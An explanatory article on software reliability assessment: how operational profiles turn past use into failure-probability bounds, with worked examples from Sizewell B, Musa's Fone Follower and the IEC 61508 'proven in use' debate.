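# Operational profiles and whether past use of software represents future use

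## How past use is turned into a claim about future reliability

Software reliability is a program's ability to do what its users require, without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Engineers and regulators have to judge it before they trust a program to shut down a nuclear reactor or control an aircraft. The most direct evidence is a record of the program running, either in tests that imitate real use or in service elsewhere. How well that record predicts future reliability depends on how closely future use resembles past use. To compare the two, they need a description of use. The standard one is the operational profile, which lists the kinds of input and operating condition a program meets and the probability of each.

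Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, pointed out that any nontrivial program has far more input combinations than anyone could test, and that a single bit out of thousands may separate an input that works from one that fails. They proposed sampling test cases in proportion to how often they occur in use, then making a statistical claim about the untested inputs.

### Why a fixed program fails at an uncertain rate

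Engineers have long used probabilities to describe how hardware fails as it wears out. It may seem odd to do the same for software, because programs don't wear out. If a program fails once on a given input, starting from a given internal state, it will fail every time those conditions recur until someone corrects the fault.

Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for European Space Agency suppliers, trace the uncertainty to two gaps in knowledge: nobody knows which possible inputs cause failures or which inputs will arrive. Further study of the code can narrow the first gap. The second would remain even if an assessor knew where every fault was, because it concerns the world outside the program.

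A few terms make this exact. A demand is one occasion on which the software has to do something: a request, or a signal that a reactor must shut down. Its description has to include everything that affects the outcome, so for a control program one demand may be a whole sequence of sensor readings, together with the program's internal state and the load on the computer. The set of inputs and states on which the software fails is its failure region, and the procedure for deciding whether a given output was a failure is the oracle. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the next demand, drawn from the operational profile, ends in failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a sum over all possible demands x:

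pfd = Σ p(x) · f(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of demand x under the operational profile, and f(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. The program and its requirements determine f, and the people and machines that use the program determine p. A fault's effect on reliability depends on the total probability, under p, of the demands on which it causes a failure, so the number of faults is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao and the space agency's manual both cite E. N. Adams's 1984 study of large IBM products, which found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of use.

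Since nobody can list every demand, assessors sort demands into demand classes, groups that they treat as one kind when they count frequencies and tests. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give the pfd in that form. If class i makes up a share p_i of all demands, and the program fails on a fraction q_i of the demands in that class, then

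pfd = Σ p_i · q_i

In an invented example, a payment program handles ordinary card payments without fault but fails on one refund in 1,000. It also fails on one foreign-currency payment in 20, because its author forgot that some currencies, such as the yen, have no equivalent of cents. A shop in a country town and a shop at an airport install identical copies.

| Demand class | Failure probability within the class | Share of demands, town shop | Share of demands, airport shop |
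|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 0 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Refund | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Foreign-currency payment | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Resulting pfd | | 0.0006 | 0.0151 |

The town shop's pfd is 0.10 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or 6 failures in 10,000 payments. The airport shop runs the same code, but its pfd is 0.10 × 0.001 + 0.30 × 0.05, or 151 in 10,000, about twenty-five times as high.

Even the figure of one in 20 depends on use, since it is the share of foreign payments made in yen and similar currencies. That share would be higher at an airport with more flights from Tokyo. A list of class frequencies therefore fully describes use only if the mix inside each class also stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini recommend describing profiles by classes, but warn about this limitation.

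### From a clean record to an upper bound

If a program has met N demands without failing, that record supports an upper limit on its probability of failure on demand (pfd). It does not justify a pfd estimate of zero, which is what dividing failures by demands gives.

If the true pfd were q, and the demands were independent of one another, the chance of N successes in a row would be (1 − q)^N. The larger q is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The assessor picks a small probability α, say 0.05, and finds the value of q at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

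(1 − q)^N = α

Any larger q would make the observed record less likely than α, and the assessor rules it out. The q that solves the equation, 1 − α^(1/N), is the confidence bound at confidence level 1 − α. To get a handier form, take logarithms of both sides, which gives N · ln(1 − q) = ln α. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, so

q ≈ ln(1/α) / N

The value of ln(1/α) is about 3.0 for 95% confidence and about 4.6 for 99%. So 3,000 failure-free demands support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and about 4,600 support it at 99%. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) note in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* that the approximation is always slightly above the exact answer, so its small error is on the safe side.

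Even when the bound is calculated correctly, it applies only to the customers whose payments were observed. With a pfd of 0.0006, the town shop has about a 55% chance of getting through 1,000 payments without a failure. If it does, the 95% bound is 0.003, comfortably above the town shop's true pfd. If an assessor applied that bound to the airport shop, it would be too low by a factor of five, and the airport shop could expect about 15 failures in its own next 1,000 payments.

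People also tend to read too much into the word "confidence". Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, call it dangerously misleading to treat the pfd as 10^-3 once the 99% bound reaches that value, because the bound gives no information about how high the pfd might be in the remaining 1% of cases. They prefer to estimate the chance of surviving a given number of future demands, which requires a Bayesian calculation that updates a stated prior belief on the evidence. Starting from the belief that every pfd between 0 and 1 is equally likely, they find that 4,602 failure-free demands give about an 82% chance that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free. That is much less reassuring than "99% confidence" sounds, and it too assumes that the next 1,000 demands come from the old profile.

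### The Sizewell B test

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, has a computer-based primary protection system that shuts the reactor down when quantities such as temperature, pressure and neutron flux leave the safe range. The required pfd was 10^-3. Testers put the final version of the software through 5,000 simulated demands, and Bishop and Povyakalo report that these supported the claim at 99% confidence. By the formula above, 5,000 demands without failure give a 99% upper bound on the pfd of about 0.00092.

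Littlewood and Wright describe evidently the same test, though they do not name the plant. A target of one failure in 1,000 demands is modest for a nuclear reactor, but they explain that other defences backed up the software, most importantly a simple secondary system that contained no software. They give 4,603 as the number of failure-free demands strictly needed. They say that the utility volunteered the test and that the licensing decision rested on qualitative arguments, whereas Bishop and Povyakalo describe the test as part of a programme that the nuclear regulator required.

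Engineers built the profile from knowledge of the plant. They first identified scenarios, such as a pipe break that drains coolant, and gave each a probability. Within each scenario they set distributions for details such as the size and position of the break. To generate a demand, they drew a scenario at random, then drew the details, and a simulator produced the corresponding stream of sensor readings. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, stress that a simulator must produce readings that the plant could produce, and in the proportions in which the plant would produce them. Profiles for other kinds of software are usually harder to build, since few programs serve a system as well understood as a reactor.

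Littlewood and Wright calculate that 6,636 demands with a single failure support the same 99% bound. The regulator would still not have accepted that result, because no one licenses a reactor protection system with a known fault. The testers would have had to correct the fault and start the count again. Littlewood and Wright also warn that if testers keep starting again with the same 4,603-demand target, any system will eventually pass, whatever its true pfd.

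### Operating hours

For software that works continuously, the natural unit is the hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to α gives λ = ln(1/α) / t, which is the formula for demands with hours in place of N.

Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) tabulates the failure-free hours for the four safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems. Level 4 is the strictest.

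| Safety integrity level | Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 10^-5 | 3 × 10^5 | 4.6 × 10^5 |
| 2 | below 10^-6 | 3 × 10^6 | 4.6 × 10^6 |
| 3 | below 10^-7 | 3 × 10^7 | 4.6 × 10^7 |
| 4 | below 10^-8 | 3 × 10^8 | 4.6 × 10^8 |

Even the lowest level requires 3 × 10^5 hours, or 34 years for a single copy running continuously, and level 4 at 99% confidence would take about 52,000 years. (Ladkin notes that the standard sets these rates for whole safety functions, including hardware, and gives no figures for software alone.) Nobody tests for that long, so the hours can only come from many copies in service with many customers, and stricter claims rely more on other people's operating history. Adding up the hours makes sense only if the customers' combined use is a fair sample of future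 use.

### What the calculation assumes

IEC 61508 attaches conditions to the calculation, and Ladkin gives a stricter version of them. Four matter here:

1. The demands in the record follow the same operational profile as the demands to come.
2. Demands are independent, so that what happens on one does not change the chance of failure on another.
3. Every failure in the record came to light.
4. The software stays the same.

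Independence is plausible for a reactor protection system, because real demands are far apart and the system returns to the same initial state after each trip. It is much less plausible for an operating system that runs for months. Ladkin gives the counterexample of a system a few microseconds away from an inevitable crash. It is certain to fail in that interval but has almost no chance of failing in an interval of the same length just after start-up, so its failure rate is not constant. He suggests that assessors treat everything from start-up to shut-down as a single demand, which restores independence but greatly reduces the number of demands in the record.

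Failures were easy to detect at Sizewell B, because every simulated accident should have ended in a reactor trip. Detection gets harder the more the correct answer depends on judgement, and Littlewood and Strigini remark that practical oracles both miss failures and raise false alarms. If failures go undetected, a record can look failure-free, and the formula then gives the same result as if no failures had occurred.

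The last condition rules out unannounced updates, because a correction may introduce a new fault of any size. Nuclear practice therefore treats corrected software as new. Musa and Ackerman use their simplest model, which has a constant failure rate, when neither the program nor its operational profile changes, as with software permanently installed in a computer terminal.

Assessors have some control over the last three conditions, since they can reset the system between tests, improve the oracle and freeze the version. They cannot guarantee the future operational profile by working on the program, because it depends on what plants, customers and surroundings do after the assessment. Disputes about past use as evidence are mostly about how strictly to read the profile condition, and whether an assessor can recalculate the bound when that condition fails.

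### Three kinds of profile shift

Use can change in its mix of inputs, in the environment or in the users. Littlewood and Strigini have examples of all of them.

When the mix of inputs shifts, the same kinds of demand arrive in new proportions, as they did between the two shops. This can happen without anyone moving the software, for instance when a factory switches products and conditions that were rare for its control system start to occur every day. New features have a similar effect on old ones, since people who start using them use some of the old ones more and some less. A shift in the mix is the easiest of the three to detect, because anyone who logs demands by class can compare the counts.

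A shift in the environment changes the conditions around the demands, such as the computer, the sensors and the other programs on the same machine. Ladkin describes software whose developer had taken care to avoid any dependence on GPS, the satellite positioning system, and assured the assessors that there was none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. A log of its inputs would not have recorded GPS reception, because nobody knew that reception was an input. Reception was still part of x in the formula, and every hour of earlier operation had sampled x with the signal present.

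The demands on software can change because the people using it change. Two drivers of the same car accelerate and change gear differently, so its software receives different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini say that users of word processors and spreadsheets differ so much that a profile for the average user may not describe any actual person. They add that people find uses for a new system that its designers never foresaw, which makes forecasts of human use less reliable than forecasts of a machine's behaviour.

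New users may also have different requirements. Zhao points out that one person may accept an answer that another considers a failure. If the new users judge outputs differently from the old ones, f changes along with p, and the old record may count as successes some outputs that the new users would have called failures.

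## The case for measuring use and testing by it

Future use depends on things outside the program, but developers can still learn a good deal about it. John Musa, a software manager at AT&T's Bell Labs in the 1970s, taught them to estimate how often customers would use each part of a product and to test each part in proportion. They could then use the failure rate in those tests to forecast the rate customers would see. He called this practice software reliability engineering. Musa (1996) explains in *The Operational Profile* that the original reason for describing use this way was to make tests, and therefore the reliability figures they produce, as realistic as possible.

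### Why faults should not count equally

Much of the case rests on Adams's finding that about a third of the faults he studied in nine IBM products would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. If 10,000 copies of a product ran continuously, such a fault would still cause about two failures a year, though any one customer would almost certainly never see one.

Suppose a program has 100 faults, of which 33 each cause a failure once in 5,000 years and two others each cause one every five years. Correcting the 33 spares a customer about one failure every 150 years, while correcting the two spares one every two and a half years, about sixty times as many. A team that corrected only the 33 could truthfully report that it had removed a third of the known faults, but its customers would see almost no reduction in failures.

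Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive maintenance comes from removing a small number of frequent faults, which users find early in a product's life. Corrections can also do harm, so once code had seen some hundreds of months of use, he thought most customers did better to correct a fault after it had caused them problems than to install every correction in advance.

Testing by use exploits the same imbalance. A fault that affects one demand in 100 will probably cause a failure within a few hundred randomly drawn tests, while one that affects one demand in ten million almost certainly won't. Statistical testing therefore tends to expose faults in roughly the order in which they would trouble users, which Littlewood and Strigini count among its main advantages.

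*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, a set of course slides by Musa and Williams (2014), illustrates the benefit of dividing test time according to use. In its example, operation A accounts for 90% of use and operation B for 10%. Each contains ten faults, and the team has ten hours, enough to find and correct ten faults in all. If the team divides the time equally, five faults remain in each operation, and the total weighted by use is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If it spends nine hours on A and one on B, the weighted total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

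By the same arithmetic, spending all ten hours on A would leave a total of only 1.0. So the example supports favouring the busy operation, but it doesn't show that effort should match use exactly. The reason to match use exactly is that the share of tests that fail is then a direct estimate of the pfd.

### From customers to operations

In Musa's 1993 account of the method, developers first list the customer groups, meaning the kinds of organisation or person that will acquire the product, and estimate each group's share of the use. They divide each customer group into user groups, whose members use the product in the same way. They then identify system modes, such as busy and quiet hours at a telephone exchange, when the pattern of use differs enough to need separate treatment. Within each mode they list the functions, which are tasks as the user sees them, and finally the operations, which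 are tasks as the finished program carries them out.

To find how often an operation occurs, developers multiply the probabilities down the levels of the profile and add the results across the groups. Suppose businesses make 40% of a telephone service's calls and 30% of those are faxes, while private subscribers make the other 60% and 5% of those are faxes. Faxes then make up 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15 of all calls. If businesses later make 60% of calls, the fax share rises to 0.20, although neither group's habits have changed. A profile built this way lets developers trace such a shift to its cause, which they couldn't do from a single list of frequencies.

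Musa and Williams teach a shorter version with five steps:

1. Identify everything that can start an operation. Besides users, including administrators and maintenance staff, this covers outside systems and the product itself.
2. List the operations that each of these starts. An operation is a major task that ends by returning control to the system. As a rough guide, it should involve more than 100 lines of code that differ from those of any other operation.
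3. Have at least one expert on each kind of initiator check that the list is complete.
4. Find how often each operation occurs in a given period.
5. Divide each rate by the total to get a probability.

### The Fone Follower profile

Musa's standard example is Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service. He adapted it from an AT&T project and changed the name and some details to protect company data. Subscribers phone the service and enter the numbers where they expect to be at various times, and the service forwards their voice calls and faxes accordingly. If nobody answers a voice call, the service tries the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then voice mail.

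Musa (1999) published a complete operational profile in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*. Musa and Williams use a later version, with somewhat different figures, to allocate 500 test cases.

| Operation | Probability, 1999 version | Probability, later version | Test cases out of 500, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 | 0.21 | 105 |
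| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 | 0.10 | 50 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 | 0.19 | 95 |
| Fax call | 0.15 | 0.17 | 85 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after page | 0.12 | 0.13 | 65 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after page | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50 |
| Subscriber enters forwarding numbers | 0.10 | 0.09 | 45 |
| Audit of part of the number database | 0.009 | 0.009 | 5 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0 |
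| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Recover from hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 |

In both versions, seven of the eleven operations account for 99% of use. The zeros in the last column come from rounding, and testers give each of those operations at least one test case instead.

These numbers determine how many test cases to write. Testers use the profile again when they run the cases, in what Musa calls load testing. They choose operations at random in the proportions of the profile, start them at random times, and let them run together as they would in the field.

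The method does not weight inputs within an operation by how often they occur in use. *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article by Musa on StickyMinds, tells testers to choose with equal probability among the kinds of input within an operation, such as local and other forwarding numbers for a fax. If most subscribers forward their faxes locally, a fault in long-distance forwarding will appear more often in the tests than in service. A fault in local forwarding will appear less often, which will make the forecast too favourable. Testers could correct this by also estimating frequencies inside each operation, but the profile would be longer.

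### Testing rare but critical operations

Recovery from hardware failure occurs once in a million operations, so tests that strictly followed the profile would hardly ever include it. Yet a failed recovery could cut off every subscriber at once. Musa and Williams call an operation critical when its success adds great value, or when its failure does serious harm to people, finances or the system. They test critical operations far more often than those operations occur in use.

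The size of the increase depends on how much more reliable the operation has to be. The objective for the whole service is at most 100 failures per million calls, and for hardware recovery it is 0.025 per million calls. Dividing the first by the second gives an acceleration factor of 4,000. The number of test cases for recovery is then

500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2

Testers must correct for this bias before they forecast what users will experience. To do this with the formula for the pfd, Σ p_i · q_i, they estimate q_i, the failure probability within an operation, from however many tests of that operation they ran. They then multiply it by p_i, the operation's share of real use rather than its share of the tests. Statisticians call the general technique importance sampling.

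Suppose testers run 100,000 operations and raise the share of recoveries 4,000-fold, from 0.000001 to 0.004. Of the 400 recoveries they run, four fail. Without correction, that is 40 failures per million operations, or two-fifths of what the objective allows for the whole service. Weighting the failure rate by the share of recoveries in actual use gives 0.01 × 0.000001, or one failure in 100 million operations. The unweighted rate still matters because one recovery in 100 leaves the service down, and an engineer would want to fix that however rarely hardware fails.

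The weighting is only as accurate as the estimate of how often hardware fails, which is hard to measure because failures are rare. Extra recovery tests don't follow the profile, so they can't count towards N in the confidence bound for a clean record.

### Sequences of operations

A list of probabilities does not show the order of operations, and some faults appear only when one operation follows another. A Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state, can describe that order. The testing method TMAP defines an operational profile in a similar way, as the chance that a user will take a certain action when the system is in a certain state. J. A. Whittaker and M. G. Thomason applied Markov chains to software testing in a 1994 paper that Musa cites in his overview.

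An invented example shows what the chain adds. Subscribers to a forwarding service can enter a number, review their list of numbers, or hang up. Office and home subscribers behave as follows.

| What has just happened | Office: next step | Home: next step |
|---|---|---|
| Call begins | enter 1/2, review 1/2 | enter 1 |
| Entered a number | enter 1/4, review 1/4, hang up 1/2 | enter 1/6, review 2/3, hang up 1/6 |
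| Reviewed the list | enter 1/2, hang up 1/2 | hang up 1 |

Let e be the average number of entries in an office call and r the average number of reviews. Subscribers reach each operation either from the start of the call or from an earlier step, so

e = 1/2 + e/4 + r/2 and r = 1/2 + e/4

The solution is e = 1.2 and r = 0.8, and the same calculation for home subscribers gives the same values. Both groups therefore have the same operational profile in the simple sense, with 60% entries and 40% reviews.

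Suppose that the program loses a number if the subscriber enters it immediately after reviewing the list. Office subscribers do this 0.4 times per call on average, and home subscribers never do. An assessor who compared only how often each operation occurred would wrongly conclude that a failure-free record from homes applied to offices.

To generate a test from the chain, a tester starts at the beginning of a call and draws each next step at random, using the probabilities in the table, until the caller hangs up. The whole call then counts as one demand, and the usual confidence bound applies to calls. For eleven operations, the modeller must estimate eleven probabilities in a simple list, but up to 121 in a chain where any operation can follow any other. If a user's next choice also depends on earlier steps, the modeller has to split the states further.

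### From test failures to a forecast

Musa and Ackerman claim that if testers select cases strictly at random according to the profile, the failure rate at the end of system testing should match the rate in the field.

Testers usually correct faults as they find them, so they can't simply divide failures by running time. Musa and Ackerman's basic model assumes that each correction lowers the failure rate by the same amount. If λ₀ is the rate at the start, ν₀ is the total number of failures that would ever occur, and m is the number so far, the current rate is

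λ = λ₀ · (1 − m/ν₀)

In their example, testers had seen 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time. The best fit put λ₀ at about 13 failures an hour and ν₀ at 105. With these values, the formula gives a little under 0.9 failures an hour. Their program's estimate is 0.85, with an upper limit of 1.47 at 95% confidence. The raw average of nearly nine an hour would have badly overstated the failure rate customers were about to see.

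Testers in this project also saved time by limiting repetition, so failures appeared about twice as fast as they would in real use. Musa and Ackerman call this testing compression, and they halve the measured failure rate to predict the rate in service.

The assumption that all corrections help equally conflicts with Adams's data, in which a few faults cause most of the trouble. Musa and Ackerman offer a second model, in which early corrections help more than later ones, and recommend it when some operations are much more frequent than others. Musa and Williams say that the equal-benefit model tends to be optimistic and the second pessimistic. They advise releasing a product only when its estimated failure rate is half the objective, to leave room for error. This is looser than nuclear practice, where any correction resets the count to zero.

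Musa's main evidence that the approach is worthwhile is a comparison between two releases of the International Definity PBX, an AT&T office switchboard. The StickyMinds article reports that customers reported a tenth as many problems, system testing took half as long and total development time fell by 30%. Thousands of the systems then ran for two years without a serious outage.

These are large gains, but an advocate of the method reports them, and he doesn't separate the profile's effect from the effects of other changes between the releases. A tenfold fall in problem reports is evidence that the product improved, but only a comparison of forecast and field figures can show whether the test results had predicted the new rate.

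### New products and the cost of a profile

A new product has no users to observe, so critics ask where its usage probabilities can come from. Musa replies that the data usually exist in business departments, where software engineers seldom look. Companies rarely approve a product without a business case, which has to estimate how much customers will use the product's functions to show that it will make a profit. An earlier release or a similar system may also have logs. If nothing else is available, Musa and Williams suggest asking a panel of experts for successive rounds of estimates, or grouping the rare operations and giving each an equal probability.

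Musa adds that a profile with errors in it is far better than none. This is convincing for dividing up test effort, because a team without a profile has to guess or treat all operations alike. For Fone Follower, testing "process fax call" and "delete a subscriber" equally would be the better plan only if the designers were very wrong about their customers.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the forecast, because testers can use a rough profile to choose the right operations to test and still get the wrong failure rate. The people who write business cases also have a motive to overstate how often customers will use new features. In 1994 Musa published a study of how sensitive the forecast is to errors in the profile.

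Musa and Williams estimate that a profile takes about half a staff hour per operation and that a typical product has between 20 and several hundred operations. A profile of 200 operations would take about 100 hours. They allow one to two weeks for a small product and longer for a large one, with less work after the first release. Musa puts the running cost of the whole practice, of which the profile is only a part, at between 0.1% and 3% of the project's budget. These figures suit products like Fone Follower, whose tasks are few enough to list. The estimate grows with every operation and transition the developers add.

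### When use changes after release

Musa advises developers to keep measuring use. Musa and Williams tell them to build products that log which operations customers run, and to determine the actual operational profile and reliability after delivery. Musa and Ackerman had already proposed usage meters that count commands or transactions. Customers would report the readings at intervals and whenever a failure occurred, so the supplier would know how long the software had run before each failure.

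The measured profile then changes which operations get the most test cases in the next release, and may also change the reliability objectives. Where developers know in advance that conditions will differ, they test for those conditions separately. For example, testers run the Japanese variation of Fone Follower with the Japanese telephone network, because subscribers can't tell whether the service or the network lost a call.

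Few teams would quickly reach the stage of measuring use under Musa's own scheme. His 1999 paper sorts organisations into five levels of maturity. At the lowest level, they divide effort evenly among functions, apart from the critical ones. At levels two to four, they work from estimated profiles, and they measure profiles in the field only at level five.

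## The case for accepting a record only when future inputs match past ones

Suppliers often want to sell an existing product into a new setting, but their field measurements describe its use elsewhere. Safety standards provide a route for this called "proven in use". IEC 61508 normally expects a supplier to develop safety software by prescribed methods and document each step, but under this route the supplier can offer a record of past operation instead.

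Engineers disagree about how closely the old use must resemble the new. Under the standard, assessors have traditionally judged this themselves. Its critics, chiefly Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld and Bev Littlewood of City University London, argue that the statistics hold only if future inputs arrive with the same frequencies as past ones.

### How the standards word the condition

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard, explained the original condition in an FAQ answer that the controls manufacturer Omron reprints in *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware ...* (2025), a support page about parts that suppliers developed outside the standard. The earlier conditions of use had to be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones. If they differed in any way, the supplier also had to show, by analysis and testing,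 that undiscovered design faults were unlikely enough for the required safety integrity level. A good record could replace evidence about the design process, but not calculations of how often the hardware would fail at random.

Ladkin's *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (2013) reports that the 2010 edition tests whether software's specified use is "sufficiently similar". The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding" and tells users to have evidence that the application is "clearly comparable". Process plants have a related rule called "prior use". EEMUA, an association of plant operators, requires data from "very similar applications" in its note *Prior use*. According to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, DO-254, the aviation guidance for airborne electronic hardware, has a counterpart called "relevant service experience".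 None of these phrases specifies how to measure similarity.

IEC 61508 is much stricter about the profile in its confidence calculation. Its annex on statistical evaluation gives the condition as "Test data distribution equal to distribution for demands during on-line operation". Jones (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes this condition beside two others from the same annex. One requires tests spread evenly over all possible inputs, and the other requires an equal chance of testing each property of the program. Tests chosen either way would match real use only by coincidence. An assessor could therefore find support in the same standard for judging similarity by eye, for requiring exact equality, and for using test distributions that ignore real use.

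### A sensor that never left its specification

Ladkin invented a case to show what can go wrong. A company has sold a rugged temperature sensor for years to plants where the air is normally at about 100°C and 95% humidity. Occasionally something in a plant fails, and for some hours the sensor is exposed to temperatures up to 500°C, saturated air and caustic substances. The plant then shuts down, staff inspect the sensor, and the software starts afresh when the plant does.

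The current version of the software has run for a year in 100 sensors. They have accumulated somewhat over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. That is enough for safety integrity level 1, which allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, at 99% confidence. (Ladkin's 2013 paper gives 95% for these hours, but his 2015 tables agree with the formula.)

A new customer's plant reaches the same extremes for a few hours every day. The sensor's specification covers them, so the assessor accepts the new use as sufficiently similar. The supplier has also had to replace some chips around the main processor because their manufacturer stopped making them. The manufacturer provides ample evidence that the new chips carry out the old instructions exactly as before.

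The new chips are more sensitive to their surroundings and send error signals, called exceptions, to the processor more often. In the new plant, four exceptions sometimes arrive at once, which had never happened before. The logging buffer has room for two such groups, so the third overflows it and the software stops. Nobody had seen this overflow in the old plants, because conditions that caused exceptions also led to a shut-down, and restarting cleared the memory.

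The sensor now fails about once every two weeks. That is roughly 300 times the rate level 1 allows and 500 times the 95% upper bound calculated from half a million hours without a failure.

"Within specification" describes the inputs that the designers meant the sensor to handle. The record shows which inputs it received, how often, and in what order. If extreme conditions had occupied one hour in 1,000 in the old plants, the half million hours would include only 500 such hours, and a plant with four a day would pass that total in about four months. The record also contained no succession of hot spells without a restart. Because the software remembers earlier exceptions, the third group of four is a different demand from the first, even at the same air temperature. An assessor who compared only the highest temperatures would have found a match and missed these differences in frequency and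 order.

The failure also required both changes, the new chips and the new plant. In the old plants, a restart would have cleared the new chips' exceptions, and in the new plant, the old chips might have produced too few exceptions to fill the buffer. Checking the chips and the plant separately could have missed the problem. Ladkin also doubts the record itself, because a logger that fails through an overflow may not log its own failure.

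### How similar is similar enough

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, require the past and future distributions of inputs to be identical and "not merely similar". In one of their examples, critical software has a maintenance mode, which technicians enter through a special combination of inputs. In that mode the software gives technicians internal data and routinely fails at its critical task. The supplier's operating record will usually omit maintenance sessions because they seem irrelevant to ordinary use, and a new customer may not know the combination exists. If the customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though the two distributions are otherwise identical.

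A short calculation shows how much difference a claim can tolerate. Suppose a small share ε of future demands is of a kind absent from the record, and the rest arrive in the old proportions. Let q be the probability of failure on the new kind. Then

future pfd = (1 − ε) · past pfd + ε · q

The record gives no information about q, the probability of failure on a demand unlike past ones. Without other evidence, an assessor has to allow for q = 1, so the future pfd could exceed the past one by nearly ε, the fraction of future demands that are unlike past ones. For a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, ε must be well below one in 1,000. For a claim of one in 100,000, the pfd could be ten times the target even if 99.99% of future demands match past ones. Maintenance mode may be worse, because one unusual input can make the software fail on the ordinary demands that follow it.

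So "sufficiently similar" could have an exact meaning, but that meaning would depend on the reliability target, and for a demanding target nobody could judge similarity by eye. In the sensor case, the target was one failure in 100,000 hours, and extreme conditions, which had been rare, came to occur for several hours a day.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter, argues that assessors cannot relax the condition a little and accept a little less confidence. Software has many sharp choice points, so a small change in its inputs can change its behaviour completely. This is true of individual inputs, but the pfd changes smoothly. If one demand in 1,000 changes to a different kind, the pfd rises by at most 0.001, though that is still a hundred times a target of 10^-5.

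In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, posted to the same mailing list, Graydon (2013) objects to the form of the argument, which he describes as an analogy: the software worked in one situation, another situation is like it, so the software will work there too. The conclusion follows only if the two situations are alike in everything that matters. Someone who knew which conditions mattered could show directly that the new situation meets them, without the analogy. Graydon doubts that engineers know this for many software systems.

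This objection helps to explain why the critics insist on the same distribution. An assessor can apply that definition of "like" without understanding the program, because a random sample of demands represents the rest whatever the reasons for success or failure. Any looser definition needs an argument, based on knowledge of the design, that the remaining differences are harmless. But suppliers mostly turn to operating records because they lack design evidence.

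Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen had raised the same difficulty earlier in *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems* (1997), written for the Finnish nuclear regulator. The regulator's rules required the probability of failure on demand for reactor shutdown to be below 10^-5 "with a good confidence". Because reliability depends partly on the operating environment, Korhonen and colleagues thought operating experience from elsewhere was of only limited use. They proposed combining the available evidence, including test results and the quality of the development process, with expert judgement in a Bayesian calculation.

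### Four or five decades without failure

*Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) describes a proven-in-use claim that came before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An American company and its partner wanted to use their software in new power reactors, and they argued that it was suitable because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Andy Loebl, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, belonged to a group that worked for the commission on such claims from 2008 to 2010. His task was to review the literature and find grounds for accepting or rejecting the argument.

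He doesn't report the decision. His working notes, which he says are mostly quotations, describe safety arguments as inductive, meaning they use a small set of data to support a claim about circumstances nobody has yet observed. The notes don't apply this to the company's record.

One copy running continuously for fifty years runs for only about 438,000 hours. That would support level 1 at 95% confidence but fall far short of level 2. Many copies would provide more hours, though Loebl doesn't give a number.

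If the software's job was to shut down a reactor, the company should have counted demands instead of hours. Ladkin puts the expected rate of emergency shutdowns at less than one a year in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2016), a talk based on his work with Littlewood. At that rate, fifty years at one plant would include fewer than 50 real demands. Even after 50 successes in a row, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure on demand would be about 0.06, or 60 times the target at Sizewell B.

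Software from the 1960s would also almost certainly have been moved to new computers and corrected since then. To judge the claim, an assessor would need to know which version ran on which machine, what it was used for there, and who would have noticed a failure.

### The 2016 conditions and the records they require

By 2013 some of the critics were rewriting the standard. In the message that Loebl was answering, Ladkin wrote that IEC's software group had asked its German members that April to draft new conditions. They finished a proposal in July, drawing on four years of discussions with Littlewood. IEC published the result in 2016 as a technical specification, a form it uses when it can't yet agree on a full standard or when a subject is still developing.

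The software part of the 2010 standard referred suppliers to conditions in the part on complete systems, which excludes software from its scope. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) sets explicit rules instead. The supplier must document every combination of input data that will occur in the intended use, and the order and timing in which the software's functions run. These combinations must have occurred in the previous use "with the same relative frequency". The hardware and the demand profiles must be identical. A supplier can make such a claim only for levels 1 and 2.

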